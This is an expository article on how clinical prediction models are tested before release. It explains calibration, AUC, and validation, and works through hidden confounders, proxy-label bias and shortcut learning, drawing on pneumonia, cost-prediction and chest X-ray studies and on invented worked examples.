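# Testing predictive models before release for hidden confounders and unforeseen failures

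## What a predictive model learns and how it is normally tested

A predictive model is a program that estimates the chance of an outcome from the recorded features of a case. Doctors use such models, for example, to judge whether an ovarian tumour is malignant or how likely a patient with covid-19 is to get worse. Some models are short formulas, and others are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers. Developers build a model from data on past patients, test it, and release it to people who act on its output for patients whose outcomes are not yet known.

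Testing before release is meant to show how a model will perform in use. The standard tests catch some problems well and miss others entirely. A model can pass all of them and still harm patients because it has learned a pattern that misleads in use, or because it fails in a group that nobody examined separately.

### Fitting a model to past cases

Building a model means choosing its weights. In a logistic regression, a common choice in medicine, each recorded feature $x_i$ (age, blood pressure, a laboratory value) gets a weight $b_i$, and the estimated chance of the outcome is

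$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_nx_n)}}$$

A computer adjusts the weights until the values of $p$ agree as closely as possible with what happened to the patients in the training data, which consists of past cases with recorded outcomes. A neural network has far more weights and a more complicated formula, but the principle is the same. The procedure does not take into account *why* a feature is associated with the outcome. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) points out that minimising average error does not separate causal signals from non-causal ones.

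A model may also fail to separate real patterns from chance ones. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) used data on 20,207 trauma patients to fit models that predicted death within 28 days from four real predictors and ten columns of random noise. A model built on all the patients scored 0.815 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they fitted models to small samples and scored each one on the same patients it was fitted to, the scores ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. These models had fitted quirks of their particular patients, which is called overfitting.

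Developers score a model on test data, which are cases that were not used to fit it. They commonly set aside a random 30% or so of their data for this. Collins and colleagues advise against doing so for most medical datasets, because it leaves too few patients for both fitting and testing, and because a developer who dislikes the result can split the data again. They prefer methods that reuse the data, such as cross-validation, in which the developer divides the data into five or ten groups, fits the model on all but one, and tests it on the one left out. The developer repeats this until each group has been left out once, then averages the scores.

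### One thousand patients

The numbers in this example are invented. A test set contains 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, and the model sorts all 1,000 into four levels of estimated risk.

| Estimated risk | Patients | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80 | 56 | 24 |
| 25% | 120 | 30 | 90 |
| 4% | 200 | 8 | 192 |
| 1% | 600 | 6 | 594 |

To use these estimates, a hospital needs a threshold above which it acts. Suppose it orders a further scan whenever the estimate is above 20%.

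| | Ill (100) | Healthy (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Scan (200) | 86 correct | 114 false alarms |
| No scan (800) | 14 missed | 786 correct |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients above the threshold, here 86%. The false alarm rate is the share of healthy patients above it, here 114 of 900, or about 13%. The percentage of correct calls is a poor guide because a model that never recommended a scan would get 90% right, compared with 87.2% for this model.

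Lowering the threshold makes the model miss fewer ill people but raise more false alarms. At 50% it catches 56 of the ill and raises 24 false alarms, while at 3% it catches 94 and raises 306. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which no statistic can determine. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) insists that this is a medical judgement. For ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, the usual threshold is 10%. Using it means accepting that up to nine women with a benign tumour have the more extensive operation for each woman with cancer who has it.

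The AUC summarises a model without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs in the example. Counting one for each pair in the right order and a half for each tie gives 81,960, so the AUC is 0.91. (ADNEX happened to reach the same figure in a test on 894 women.)

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be excellent even when the scores are useless as risk estimates. Van Calster and colleagues give the extreme example of dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100. The AUC stays the same, but even women at very high risk now have estimates too low to recommend the larger operation. The divided estimates lack calibration, which is the agreement between estimated risks and observed frequencies. The invented model is calibrated, since exactly 30 of the 120 patients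 with an estimate of 25% are ill.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two British heart-risk models on two million patients. Their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual threshold of 20%, the model with the lower AUC selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment. The other selected 206 because it overestimated risk. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of models for heart surgery, found that calibration is still the measure studies most often leave out.

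### Internal and external validation

Cross-validation and random splits are forms of internal validation, in which the test patients come from the same source as the training patients. This is enough to expose overfitting, but it does not show how the model will perform at another hospital, where the patients, equipment and doctors' habits may all be different.

External validation means testing the finished model on data from a place or period that its developers did not use. Performance may hold up or drop. Developers of a covid-19 model held out each of nine UK regions in turn and refitted the model on the rest, a method that falls between internal and external validation. Collins and colleagues report that the AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77 across the regions. A model for blocked coronary arteries, built at 18 European and American centres, did worse in Innsbruck, where its AUC was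 0.69 and its risk estimates were too high and too extreme.

Even several good external test results cover only the places and years tested. Collins and colleagues say that nobody can prove a model is always valid, and they dislike the label "validated" because it suggests otherwise.

Many models are never externally validated. *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes*, a review of 103 models for use after diabetes in pregnancy, found internal validation for 43 and external validation for 12. Nine of those 12 external tests used later patients from the same centre, and none was run by an independent team. Products on the market are not obviously better tested. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared up to 2023. Where the public summary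 gave the method of data collection, 83% of the studies used only existing records. The median sample size, where reported, was 300.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, traced 34 of the 1,357 cleared devices to a registered trial, and three to a trial whose main measure was patient outcomes. They found the trials through links in FDA summaries, so they would have missed any trial that no summary mentions. The true count is probably higher, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that few of these devices have been tested on patient outcomes.

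External validation tests how well a model handles distribution shift, which is a systematic difference between its training data and the cases it is used on. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) lists shifts that may occur in the mix of patients, the share of them who are ill, how the disease shows itself, the machine that takes the images, and how doctors label the cases.

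In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a shift between training and test data. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and added a faint watermark to 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. Models trained on these pictures reached an AUC of 0.92 on test pictures watermarked in the same proportions, but only 0.79 when half the pictures of each animal had the watermark. Models trained on evenly watermarked pictures scored about 0.89 on both test sets. The models that relied on the watermark therefore looked better on the standard test, in which training and test data come from the same source.

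### What a confounder is

In the watermark experiment, the mark acts as a confounder. The term comes from epidemiology, where the aim is to estimate the effect of a cause. *The disjunctive cause criterion by VanderWeele* (Ikram, 2019) briefly defines a confounder as a common cause of the exposure and the outcome.

*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a New Zealand model of heart disease. For a certain woman who smokes and takes blood pressure pills, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%, which drops to 8% if the entry is changed to "no pills". Earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model does not include, probably led to both the prescription and the higher risk. The pills themselves are very unlikely to have caused the difference.

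An older definition of a confounder included any variable associated with both exposure and outcome. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) explain that this definition fails because adjusting for some such variables creates bias where there was none. Suppose anxious patients visit the clinic often and ask for a certain drug. Frail patients also visit often, and they die sooner. Anxiety and frailty are unrelated, and the drug has no effect. The number of visits is associated with both the drug and death, so it is a confounder under the older definition. But among frequent visitors, patients who are not anxious are less likely to ask for the drug and more likely to be frail. Comparing patients with equal numbers of visits would therefore make the drug appear to save lives.

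Their own definition avoids this. Let $A$ be the exposure, and $Y_a$ the outcome a patient would have if the exposure were set to $a$. There is no confounding given a set of variables $S$ if

$$Y_a \perp A \mid S$$

that is, if among patients who are alike on $S$, knowing who had the exposure gives no clue to how they would have fared under it. A confounder is a variable, fixed before the exposure, that belongs to at least one *minimal* set of this kind, meaning a set from which nothing can go without breaking the condition. Clinic visits do not qualify, because the condition already holds with no adjustment at all.

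A predictive model isn't meant to estimate the effect of an exposure, so some epidemiologists, including Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021), conclude that the word "confounder" does not apply to it. In *Prediction or causality?*, they judged that 46 of 180 observational studies in leading medical journals mixed up prediction with causation, and they counted it as a mistake when researchers listed leftover confounding as a weakness of a purely predictive study.

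Machine learning researchers often use "confound" for any misleading association that a model exploits. Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017), in *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, give a more precise definition that testers can use. A confound affects the input data (brain scans, in their case), and its association with the outcome in the sample doesn't represent the one in the population where the model will be used. By this definition, sex could be a confound for one intended use of a model but not for another.

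For a predictive model, a confounder is a factor linked to both the inputs and the outcome, which creates an association that misleads when the model is used. It is hidden if nobody recorded it, or if it was recorded but the testers do not recognise it as a confounder. Clark and colleagues knew about their watermark because they had added it themselves.

### Forecasts and decisions

Whether an association misleads depends on how people use the forecast. If a health service wants to estimate how many heart patients to expect in five years, the 11% may be a good number to use. Taking the pills indicates a history of high blood pressure, and will continue to do so as long as doctors prescribe them for the same reasons. But if the woman takes the gap between 11% and 8% as a reason to stop her pills, she could be harmed.

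Trouble of this sort does not even require a confounder. van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024), in *From algorithms to action*, imagine a model that predicts survival in advanced lung cancer from how fast the tumour is growing. It correctly gives patients with fast-growing tumours less time. A doctor might then spare them radiotherapy as pointless, when fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to it best. Those patients now die sooner, and the model still looks accurate, since it had predicted early deaths for them all along. A check of forecasts against outcomes would find nothing wrong. (A pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk had a related fault.)

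Researchers disagree about how far this counts against ordinary predictive models. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, think an earlier article overstated the case when it called non-causal models possibly futile at best and harmful at worst, because such models are meant to estimate a probability, whatever the causes. Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2021), in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, also accept non-causal predictions for many purposes. That seems right, and it is compatible with the lung cancer example. The danger begins when acting on a forecast changes the treatment assumed in that forecast.

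### Errors, failure modes and the unforeseen

Liu and colleagues define an error as any inaccurate output. They would also count a correct output that the model reached through a clearly faulty process, because it points to future errors. A failure mode is a tendency to err repeatedly under particular conditions.

In the invented test set, the model missed 14 of the 100 ill patients. If those 14 have nothing in common, the misses are separate errors. But suppose ten of the ill patients came from one clinic, and the model missed eight of them. Sensitivity is then 20% at that clinic and 93% everywhere else, while the overall figure is still 86%. This pattern of errors is a failure mode, and because it affects one identifiable group of patients, it is also a subgroup failure.

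A tester can find this failure before release if they suspect that clinics might differ and the records name the clinic. It is then a known risk and takes an afternoon to measure. If nobody suspects a difference, or the records leave out the clinic, the failure is unforeseen, and the 14 misses look like random error.

A team can list the known risks and work through them, but it cannot do this for unforeseen ones. A tester could divide the same 1,000 patients by age, scanner, medication, hour of admission, and every combination of these, and still miss a factor that nobody wrote down. Liu and colleagues say that one tool in their audit, a structured review of possible failures, is valuable because it prompts critical thought, not because it ensures that every risk has been anticipated. A developer who has searched for a month and found nothing cannot tell whether another month would reveal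 a problem, and meanwhile patients whom the model might have helped go without it. Developers therefore have to decide how far to search before release, with nothing in the search itself to show when it is complete.

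## When past treatment hides a patient's risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several American institutions tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home with antibiotics. About 11% of the patients in one of their datasets died, so most could in principle stay at home. This would save money and be safer for them, because a hospital is a risky place for someone with a weak immune system. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project, which Caruana had worked on as a graduate student.

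In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) fitted eight models to the records of 9,847 hospital patients and tested them on another 4,352. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. Their AUC was only about 0.02 higher than that of logistic regression on these patients, but on another dataset a neural network reached 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

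A less accurate method produced rules that a doctor could read. Its developers, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, worried about sending home patients who should be in hospital. In *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models* (1995), they pointed out that the model with the highest overall accuracy is not necessarily the best at avoiding a particular kind of mistake. On one of the datasets, their method learned the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying, which would have led to the mistake they feared.

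The rule was true of the records. Doctors considered these patients to be in great danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner. Intensive care was not among the 46 features recorded for each patient in the 1997 comparison. It was therefore a hidden confounder, linked to asthma on one side and to survival on the other. (An epidemiologist would call it a mediator, because the asthma led to the treatment.)

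### Why the researchers withheld the neural network

Nobody could interpret the neural network, but the researchers assumed it had learned the same pattern because the pattern was in the data. The logistic regression model had learned it, as its negative weight for asthma showed. Anyone could correct that error by setting the weight to zero or making it positive.

Caruana and colleagues mention that the researchers could also have repaired the neural network by retraining it without asthmatics, removing the asthma feature, or relabelling every asthmatic in the training data as having died. The researchers held it back because they could not tell what else it had learned. Their example was pregnant women with pneumonia. If doctors also treat them more aggressively, the records will show a lower death rate for them, and a neural network could learn to recommend sending them home. The project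 went ahead only with models people could read, such as logistic regression.

This was a costly choice if the neural network really was better at sorting the other patients. But its AUC showed how well it ranked patients who had all received the usual care, and some of its lead may have come from picking up more patterns like the asthma one. The researchers had no way to find out how much. I.e. they knew the danger was real and could not measure the benefit, which seems a good enough reason to give up the extra accuracy. (A readable model fitted to the same data in 2015 turned up two more suspicious patterns, for chronic lung disease and chest pain.)

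### Risk under past treatment and risk at home

Let $X$ be a patient's recorded features, $T$ the treatment, and $Y$ the outcome, with $Y = 1$ for death. As before, $Y_t$ is the outcome the patient would have under treatment $t$. A model fitted to past cases estimates

$$P(Y=1 \mid X=x) = \sum_t P(T=t \mid X=x)\, P(Y_t=1 \mid X=x, T=t)$$

This is an average over the treatments that people actually received. Each treatment counts in proportion to how often doctors gave it to patients with these features. A doctor who is thinking of sending the patient home needs a different number:

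$$P(Y_{\text{home}}=1 \mid X=x)$$

The model's estimate of a patient's risk equals the patient's risk at home if doctors used to send all such patients home, or if the risk is the same wherever they are treated. If doctors put every asthmatic in intensive care, their risk at home has zero weight in the model's estimate.

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 10,000 patients with pneumonia, 1,000 have asthma. Asthmatics have a 20% risk of death at home and a 5% risk in intensive care, and everyone else has a 10% risk in either place. In the past, doctors put all the asthmatics in intensive care.

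| | Patients | Past deaths | Model's estimate | Risk at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 20% |
| No asthma | 9,000 | 900 | 10% | 10% |

A model with asthma as its only feature ranks asthmatics as the safest group, though they are in the most danger. If the hospital sends home everyone whose estimated risk is below 8%, it sends home only the asthmatics, and 200 of them die instead of 50.

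More records from the same hospital would not help, because even ten million of them would look the same whether the risk at home was 20% or 60%. They would only make the estimate of the 5% more precise. A few exceptions to the doctors' habit would not help much either. Suppose the risk at home was 20%. If the doctors had sent home a random tenth of the asthmatics, the death rate among asthmatics would have been 6.5%, still well below the other group's 10%. The doctors would have had to send home a third of the asthmatics for the two groups to look equally risky.

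The real project had this difficulty with all its patients, because Cooper and colleagues used hospital patients' records, which could not show how anyone would have fared at home. Even the claim that asthmatics are at high risk without hospital care is a medical judgement, and Caruana and colleagues give no figures for it.

A random test split cannot expose the error, because the same doctors treated the patients in both the training and test data. About 5% of the asthmatics in the test data die, as predicted, so the model appears perfectly calibrated. In the invented example, the model has an AUC of 0.53, which is low because it has only one feature. Replacing the asthmatics' predicted 5% with their true risk at home lowers the AUC to 0.47, which is worse than guessing, even though the ranking is now right for the decision. External validation is just as misleading at any hospital that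 also puts its asthmatics in intensive care.

*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), a later paper from the project, says it is important to seek models with the highest possible predictive performance. That is good advice for forecasting deaths under the usual care. Caruana considers the uncorrected model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before hospitals use it for admissions. For admissions, a higher AUC can simply mean that a model relies more on doctors' treatment habits.

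### Outcomes that stand in for the real target

The pneumonia records at least contained the outcome developers cared about. Developers often have to predict a proxy label instead, meaning something easier to record. Past care can then distort the label itself.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The help was meant for people with complex health needs, but the model predicted how much a patient would cost in the coming year. The researchers compared its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with what the patients later cost and how ill they were.

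The model's cost forecasts were well calibrated for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But the scores were a poor measure of need. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. The number of diagnoses is an imperfect label because it depends partly on who gets to see a doctor, but blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

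The explanation was that Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An accurate forecast of cost therefore underestimated how much help Black patients needed. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest poorer access to care, less trust in it, and discrimination as possible reasons for the lower spending. They simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

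They also trained three new models the same way, each on a different label. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. All three models predicted one another's outcomes reasonably well, so a developer comparing them on accuracy would have had little warning of how much the choice of label mattered.

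Doctors made the final decision on whether to enrol many of the patients, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if enrolment had followed the scores without regard to race.

This fault was easier to repair than the asthma fault, because the health system already had data on how ill its patients were. The manufacturer confirmed the finding on 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

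### Predictions that make themselves true

If a hospital had used the neural network to send asthmatics home, more of them would have died than predicted, and someone would probably have noticed. In the lung cancer example from the previous section, the harm is harder to notice, because withholding radiotherapy makes the forecast of an early death come true.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when this can happen. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it, and harmful if the outcomes of some group get worse. A model can be both, as another set of invented numbers shows. A hospital used to give radiotherapy to everyone, and now gives it only to patients with slow-growing tumours, because the model predicts that they will live longer.

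| | Patients | Alive at six months, before | Alive at six months, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 100 | 50 | 30 |

Twenty more patients have died, and the model's AUC has risen from 0.55 to 0.65 because the two groups are now further apart.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUC never falls when the treatment helps (or at least does no harm) and doctors reserve it for patients with a good forecast. Whether this is good or bad news depends on what the doctors did before. If they used to treat everyone, the model has taken a useful treatment away from some patients. If they used to treat no one, it has brought the treatment to some, and the AUC rises in that case too.

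A model's AUC can also fall because the model is helping patients. If a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors give them a drug that works, fewer of them have heart attacks. Their outcomes then look more like everyone else's, which lowers the AUC. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a useful model.

Calibration is more informative here. The cancer model had predicted that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive six months, but only 30% now do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after release cannot have changed anyone's chances. Either doctors treated each group as before, or the change in treatment made no difference. So a model that improves care should lose some calibration, with patients doing better than it predicted. Other changes at the hospital can produce the same gap, so the gap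 alone is weak evidence of the model's effect.

The proofs assume a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one, so they do not cover most real models. But they do show that good performance before release, even in external validation, does not guarantee that patients will benefit.

### Possible repairs

The simplest repair is to drop the misleading feature. Without asthma, the model in the invented pneumonia example would give all 10,000 patients a risk of 9.5%, less than half the risk asthmatics face at home. A real model could do worse, because other features are associated with asthma. The pneumonia records included wheezing and chronic lung disease, and a retrained model could shift part of the asthma effect onto those, where it would be harder to find. The cost model was biased even though it did not use race. Caruana insists that developers keep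 suspect features in the model.

Retraining the model without asthmatics leaves it with no information about them, so this repair makes sense only if the hospital also stops using the model on asthmatics.

Editing the model keeps the feature and changes its effect. In logistic regression this takes a minute, but the right value is not in the records, so a doctor has to supply it from experience. Editing also corrects only the errors that someone has noticed. Relabelling all the asthmatics as deaths avoids having to choose a value, but it gives every one of them a risk near 100%, however mild their illness. Caruana and colleagues concede that this confuses care with death.

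A more thorough fix is to include the treatment in the model and estimate the risk under each option, which is called prediction under intervention. This requires records that show which treatment each patient received, and some patients of each kind must have received each option. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gave an example where the second condition fails. If a hospital gives a daily aspirin to every patient with a certain heart disease, nobody can learn from its records what would happen to those patients without it.

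There is also a third condition, which is harder to check. Given the recorded features, there must be no confounding, in the sense defined in the previous section:

$$Y_{\text{home}} \perp T \mid X$$

Suppose the doctors in the invented example had sent home the 100 mildest asthmatics, and eight of them had died. The model would estimate that an asthmatic sent home has an 8% risk of death, again below the 10% for everyone else, but the average asthmatic would face a 20% risk at home. If the records do not include the severity of the asthma, no test on those records will reveal the mistake.

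Randomising the treatment would solve this, but doctors cannot ethically choose at random which asthmatics with pneumonia to send home when they believe those patients are in danger. They can randomise access to the model instead. In a cluster randomised trial, some doctors get the model, others work without it, and researchers compare their patients' outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best way to show that using a model is safe, since it measures the effect on patients directly, whatever the model has learned.

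But if the model is harmful, the trial reveals this by harming some of the patients in it, and the average can hide harm to a small group. Suppose the invented pneumonia model sends all the asthmatics home but helps doctors cut the death rate among the other 9,000 patients from 10% to 8%. Total deaths drop from 950 to 920, so the trial counts as a success, even though four times as many asthmatics have died.

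## Models that rely on incidental cues

Asthma skewed the pneumonia model's predictions because of how doctors treated it, but asthma was still part of a patient's medical condition. A model can also rely on cues unrelated to anyone's illness, such as the make of a scanner or a marker in the corner of an X-ray. A cue is a shortcut if it predicts the outcome in the training data but might not elsewhere, as with the watermark on the dog photographs. Researchers call a model's reliance on such cues shortcut learning.

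Most of the evidence comes from models that read medical images. Unlike the pneumonia records, an X-ray is a grid of pixels with no separate entry for the make of scanner, and traces of the scanner may be spread over the whole image.

### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

In a hypothetical example, two hospitals each contribute 1,000 chest X-rays to a dataset. A disease is common at the first hospital and rare at the second. A model recognises only which hospital an X-ray came from, so the risk it predicts for every patient is the disease rate at their hospital.

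| | Ill | Healthy | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Second hospital | 30 | 970 | 3% |

There are 330 × 1,670 = 551,100 pairs of an ill and a healthy patient. In 291,000 of them the ill patient comes from the first hospital and the healthy one from the second, so the model ranks them correctly. In 21,000 it is the other way round. The other 239,100 pairs are ties, which count half:

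$$\text{AUC} = \frac{291{,}000 + 119{,}550}{551{,}100} \approx 0.745$$

Within each hospital, all the scores are equal, so the AUC is 0.5. The model does not detect the disease itself, yet it has a fairly good AUC and perfect calibration on the pooled data, and a random test split would confirm both.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found something close to this in real data. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained neural networks on the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays, separately and together, and kept the Indiana X-rays for external validation. The AUCs on X-rays held back from training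 were as follows.

| Training data | Mount Sinai | NIH | Both pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but at each hospital it did about as well as the network trained there alone. Its higher pooled score came from telling the hospitals apart. After outside review, the researchers added a rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, and it scored 0.861.

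In Indiana the jointly trained network's score dropped to 0.815, which was still higher than the scores of the other two networks. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so these differences are uncertain. Pooling the data may even have helped the network, but the score of 0.931 overestimated how well it would perform at a new hospital. A hospital that adopted the network because of that score would have got a much weaker one than it expected.

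In a second experiment, the researchers tested the explanation directly by drawing five datasets, each with 10,000 Mount Sinai patients, 10,000 NIH patients and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Rate at NIH | Rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, pooled test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
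| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Networks that did better on the pooled test did worse in Indiana. With 39 cases, the difference between any two adjacent rows in the last column means little, but the pattern holds across all the rows. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison, where the hospitals differed in many ways at once.

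Removing the cue would have been difficult. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. But when the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 squares, an average of 36 squares per image were individually enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would have left many other clues.

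A model trained and used at a single hospital may still rely on incidental cues. Within Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department in all 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers later discovered that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

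Some of the difference between hospitals came from labelling rather than disease. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays counted a case as positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. A shortcut can therefore predict a case's label without predicting whether the patient was ill.

### Hip fractures and matched test sets

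Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, looked for such cues systematically. They used 17,587 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai to train models to predict whether there was a fracture, five facts about the patient, and 14 facts about the hospital's handling of the case. All 20 models beat guessing. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner's model, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for fracture. Facts about the hospital's handling, without any image, predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89.

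The cues were therefore visible in the images and informative about fractures. To find out whether the fracture model depended on them, the researchers built matched test sets. They kept all 207 test X-rays with a fracture and paired each with the X-ray without a fracture that was most similar on a chosen list of variables, using each X-ray only once. They then scored the finished model on these pairs. A variable that is equally common among X-rays with and without a fracture can no longer help the model tell them apart. In the invented example, pairing every ill patient with a healthy one from the same hospital leaves 300 of each at the first hospital and 30 of each at the second, and the AUC of the model that recognises hospitals falls from 0.745 to 0.5.

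| Variables matched | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure is indistinguishable from guessing. If the researchers had matched only on age and sex, the model would have passed. The main limitation of matching is that it requires a record of the variable for every case and cannot show the effect of a variable the tester left out. The researchers noted that the largest public collections of X-rays lacked details of the scanner or the hospital's procedures.

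Such models can detect fractures. This one was weak by design, because the researchers wanted to compare many models quickly. It was trained on only 572 fractures, with images shrunk to 299 pixels across. The researchers repeated the test on a model that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, and its AUC was 0.99 on both the random and the fully matched test sets. That model cropped the image to the hip joint, then examined it at a much higher resolution. However, its test was easier because the Australian records offered fewer variables to match on.

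It is debatable whether a model should lose credit for using patient variables, since old age and a recent fall do make a fracture more likely. Badgeley and colleagues accept that a model working alone may benefit from such information. They worry, however, that a radiologist who already knows about the fall may take the model's score as separate evidence and so count the fall twice. In a simulation, combining the image score with the patient data as though they were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model fitted to both together, a small loss that a doctor would have no way of noticing.

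### Shortcuts that survive external validation

Early in the covid-19 pandemic, many developers built models to detect the disease on chest X-rays. Positive images were scarce, so developers often took those from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach with 408 positive images, mostly from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. A model could therefore predict the diagnosis perfectly from any visible difference that separated the two sources.

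Their models did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers then trained new models on the Spanish X-rays, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from one region. These models also did well on held-out images from the same source but poorly on images from elsewhere. The negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, in different years, and the models apparently relied on the resulting differences.

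The networks' complexity probably did not cause the drop, because simpler models showed the same drop. Different definitions of a positive case in the two datasets probably do not explain it either, since it persisted when a Spanish X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of covid-19 on it.

The researchers also changed the suspected cues and measured the effect on the model's output. They swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's predicted odds of covid-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell to about 1/280 of their former value for the positive one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had as large an effect on the negative image, and none did on the positive. This is direct evidence that the marker influenced the model, at least for those two images, but testers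 can only run this check on a cue they already suspect.

The covid-19 models failed external validation, but a model can rely on some shortcuts and still pass. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the body at new hospitals as well as at the original ones. If either cue is associated with covid-19 at both sets of hospitals, a model can use it without its performance dropping at the new ones.

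External validation can miss a model's reliance on an incidental cue when the same cue is present at the second hospital. Suppose two hospitals each X-ray half their patients with a portable scanner because they are too ill to move, and 30% of these patients have the disease, compared with 3% of those who walk to the fixed scanner. A model that recognises only the type of scanner has an AUC of 0.745 at the first hospital and the same AUC in external validation at the second. Its predictions only identify which patients were too ill to move, which the doctors already knew when they chose the scanner.

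Zech and colleagues describe a case that resembles both a shortcut and the asthma problem. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and a model can learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. Such a model could do well at every hospital that uses these tubes and still miss collapsed lungs in new emergency patients, who do not have a tube yet.

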